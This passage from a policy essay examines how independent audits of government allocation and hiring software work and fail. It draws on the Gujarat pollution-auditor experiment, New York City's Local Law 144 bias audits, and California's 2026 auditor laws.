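The row on fixed rules matters most for the cases that ended in court. The European and American definitions of AI both exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, so neither definition would have covered it. The Canadian directive covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including simple rules. Under it, a department proposing a scheme like Robodebt would have had to complete the questionnaire and publish the answers. That might not have stopped the scheme, but lawyers for welfare recipients could have read how it worked before the first debt notice went out.

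Departments have published few of these assessments. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University counted 303 automated tools in Canadian government, while the federal website listed only 18 assessments. Many of the tools make no decisions about individuals or are older than the directive, so the difference doesn't prove that departments broke the rules. But the website lists only completed assessments, so a reader can't tell whether a missing tool is exempt or its department skipped the assessment.

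## Independent auditors

Most government rules on allocation software let the agency or the vendor check its own work first. The vendor has as much reason as the agency to conclude that the software works, because it hopes to sell it elsewhere. An outside auditor has less to lose from finding faults. A specialist firm can also examine one vendor's product for many agencies and learn what to look for, which a small housing office can't afford to do alone. And it can report problems before a system harms anyone, whereas courts usually act afterwards.

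But an auditor can work outside both organisations and still depend on them. Suppose a water district hires a firm to check whether its software maintains a minimum supply of drinking water. The district can hire another firm next year, so the auditor may lose a client by reporting a breach. The vendor decides which parts of the software the auditor may see. If nobody has defined a breach, the auditor and the district agree on a definition themselves. The report may go only to the district, and even a damning report changes nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it. Residents need to know about these arrangements before they can rely on the report, even if they are told the auditor is independent.

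### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how such arrangements affect auditors comes from audits of factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to have outside auditors measure their emissions in three seasons of each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, when the visits and laboratory tests would have cost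 about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

The study covered 473 plants and left about half of them under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
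- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to these back-checks earned more.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. If the standard deviation for a pollutant is 50, an auditor who reports 190 where the back-check finds 240 scores −1. The researchers averaged the water and air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

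Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to make such false reports. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

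Chance decided which plants got the new system, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain the result. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors. Higher fees can't be the whole explanation either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Auditors would typically have earned more by taking the higher fee and still skipping measurements, so the back-checks or the fear of losing future work probably mattered.

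The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks have little effect if plants can still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in clients, and the same is true of random assignment if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. The new system also didn't solve the problem of missing audits. Roughly three plants in ten in each group filed none, though some of these had closed or considered themselves exempt.

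### Pollution limits and fairness scores

A regulator could copy most of this for allocation software. It could collect a fee from every agency or vendor, assign auditors at random, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Repeating them should be easier than in Gujarat, where pollution varies between visits. The same version of a program usually gives the same results for the same records, although a language model may not.

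The second test needs to be unannounced. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day. A vendor that knows the test date could likewise submit an adjusted version of its product and install a different one afterwards.

Fairness audits are harder to back-check than pollution audits. Two careful teams testing the same chimney should find about the same amount of sulphur dioxide, but equally careful auditors of a benefits model can reach opposite conclusions from the same counts if one uses the false positive rate and the other the false discovery rate. A third auditor could confirm both rates without settling which measure matters. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm here, because it would reward them for guessing which measure the back-checkers will use.

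This problem is more serious for some values than for others. A floor of 50 litres per person per day has an agreed unit, so a back-check team could compare an auditor's report with meter readings, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. Measuring "fair shares between farms" requires somebody to choose a formula first. If auditors choose it, they are doing the legislature's job, and they may choose different formulas.

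Gujarat also had legal limits and a regulator that could shut a plant down. Honest reports led to less pollution because plants expected the regulator to act on them. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The findings are least likely to apply where an audit has no limit to test against and a bad result brings no penalty.

### New York City's bias audits

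New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial software. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Although these tools allocate jobs rather than public resources, they rank people much as a housing score does. An employer that uses one must commission an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates across sex and racial groups, using the same ratio as Galdón-Clavell's team in Barcelona.

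The law requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome. But *Auditing Work* (2024) points out that the employer hires the auditor. The employer can therefore choose a lenient one, as plants in Gujarat could.

Few audits appeared under the law. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

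Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs one. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, may consider itself exempt, or may have withheld a bad result. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

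Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above the usual warning level of 0.80. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair. If 100 employers commissioned audits and the 30 with ratios below 0.80 kept theirs private, all 70 published audits would be passes.

Employers have a reason to behave this way. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied with it, but the published figure could help someone sue under other discrimination laws. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fines for breaking Local Law 144, which go up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation.

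Enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, summarises a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The city relied on complaints, although applicants can seldom know whether a tool scored them or whether the law covers it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department in charge. That department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

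The Comptroller's review was in effect a back-check, though it checked the regulator and came almost two and a half years after the law took effect. Because the audits were public, the Comptroller could carry out this review, and Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues could collect and analyse the documents that the law had produced (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps the advice confidential. An employer could use the review to correct a biased tool, but the applicants it had already rejected would probably never hear of it.

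### How a biased system can pass

An audit can be accurate but too narrow. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process or some part of it.

The choice can determine the result. Suppose 1,000 people from group X and 1,000 from group Y apply for public housing, and the agency uses two tools in turn.

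| Stage | Group X | Group Y | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | 500 of 1,000 pass | 450 of 1,000 pass | 0.90 |
| Ranking of those who passed | 200 of 500 get a flat | 153 of 450 get a flat | 0.85 |
| Whole process | 200 of 1,000 | 153 of 1,000 | 0.765 |

Each of the two tools stays above 0.80, but the whole process falls below it. An agency that orders a separate audit of each tool therefore gets two accurate, favorable reports without a measurement of the whole process.

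The choice of groups can narrow an audit too. New York's law covers sex and race. In 2023 the federal employment commission settled a case about software that automatically rejected older applicants. Such a tool could do well in a New York audit, because the law doesn't require the auditor to look at age.

Other problems stay hidden because the auditor can't see inside the system. Most employers in New York rent their tools, so neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the vendor's software and training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With *black-box access*, an auditor can send a system cases and observe the results. With *white-box access*, an auditor can inspect the system's internal workings, such as a model's learned numbers. *Outside-the-box access* covers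 documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

Black-box testing can miss rare faults. For example, a water program might ignore the minimum drinking-water supply whenever the reservoir is below 30 percent and a particular river gauge is out of service. If one random test case in 10,000 meets both conditions, an auditor who runs 1,000 random cases has just under a 10 percent chance of finding the fault. An auditor who reads the code could find the rule in an afternoon. A learned model has no line of code containing the rule, but an auditor with access to its internals can search directly for inputs that make it fail.

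Documents sometimes matter more to an audit than software testing does. Testing Robodebt's software, for example, would not have uncovered the lawyers' warnings in the department's files.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. This disagrees less with Casper and colleagues than their title suggests, since an auditor may need more than the minimum. An auditor in New York may not get even black-box access, because anyone can calculate selection rates from an employer's records without running the tool.

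### Possible remedies

Vendors object that outside auditors might leak trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. For example, an auditor could sign a confidentiality contract, work on the vendor's premises on a computer with no network connection, and leave with only the results. Where the agency's own staff run the tests for outsiders, as in Amsterdam, a second auditor could rerun a random sample on site.

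Accreditation, a popular proposal, would keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but it is a poor substitute for changing who chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's pollution auditors already had degrees and certificates, and a regulator could strike them off, yet they still filed false reports. They had the skill to measure pollution correctly, and did so once they no longer depended on the plants for work.

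Published standards make it harder to narrow an audit without anyone noticing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts the methods of financial auditing to New York's law. Its criteria cover differences in outcomes between groups, as the law requires, and add the organisation's governance and risk assessment. Its writers carry out such audits and would benefit from selling larger ones, but a reader can compare any audit with the criteria and see what it leaves out. A standard could also make every auditor use the same measure of fairness, which is part of what a legal limit does for pollution. People who disagree about the measure would then have to argue with whoever writes the standard, so audit firms shouldn't write it alone.

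Journalists, researchers and affected groups don't depend on the party they audit for their next contract, and they choose their own questions. About a year and a half before the Comptroller reported, the students in New York showed how little the law had produced. People who live with a system's decisions also know where to look for its mistakes. In Arkansas, their lawsuits exposed those in the home-care software.

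Journalists and affected groups rarely have a right to see the system. They can't examine every system every year, and they tend to look where they already suspect harm. They are better at finding questions that official auditors have missed than at replacing those auditors. An agency could therefore ask claimants what to test before it hires an auditor, and later send them the auditor's report.

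### New rules for auditors and developers in 2026

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors. Both apply to AI in general, including the large models that agencies increasingly want to use.

The first, SB 813, lets the state recognize auditors it considers competent. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and methods, and the state will consider their expertise and independence. Nobody has to hire one of these organizations, and a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a voluntary framework for independent assessments of safety risks.

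An approved organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But a company that dislikes a report can still hire a different organisation next time. Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help develop the criteria. The state consults consumer groups and unions, among others, "as appropriate".

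According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new state commission write standards for assessing AI systems. These would have included a minimum level based on existing law and a more demanding one for safety. The final law concentrates instead on who qualifies as an auditor. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers also dropped a rule that courts would presume the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Developers therefore have less reason to buy a favourable report, but also less reason to commission an audit at all.

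The second law, AB 1405, regulates compliance auditors. SB 813 defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a public state register may conduct covered audits, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not seek a job with the audited party during the audit, or take on an audit if they have an interest that would be expected to impair their independence. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

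Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Audit firms are barred from punishing employees for protected whistleblowing. This could matter a good deal, since a junior employee may be the only outsider who knows that a report is false. The auditor must give the audited party a signed report, but the summary mentions no duty to publish it, so Californians may learn less from these audits than New Yorkers do from theirs.

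California's approach looks much like Gujarat's before the experiment, with approved auditors, rules about conflicts of interest and the threat of removal. Neither SB 813 nor the summary of AB 1405 provides for random assignment, payment from a central fund or back-checks, though lawmakers could add them later. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who regards the two laws as a first step and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

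Developers of large models have also made promises that no law enforces. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Evaluators inside a company may see far more than those who can only send test cases, but the company can withdraw its invitation.

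None of these laws and promises requires anyone to check the values in an allocation system. SB 813 refers to the risks posed by an AI system but doesn't list them, so an auditor could examine whether a model neglects some claimants when it divides a resource, or could look only at cybersecurity. A covered audit tests compliance with state law, so it protects a value only if state law already does. If California required every allocation system to guarantee each household a minimum amount of water, auditors could check for a specific number of litres. Without such a rule, a water district could pass a covered audit whether its software used maximin or maximised the total benefit.
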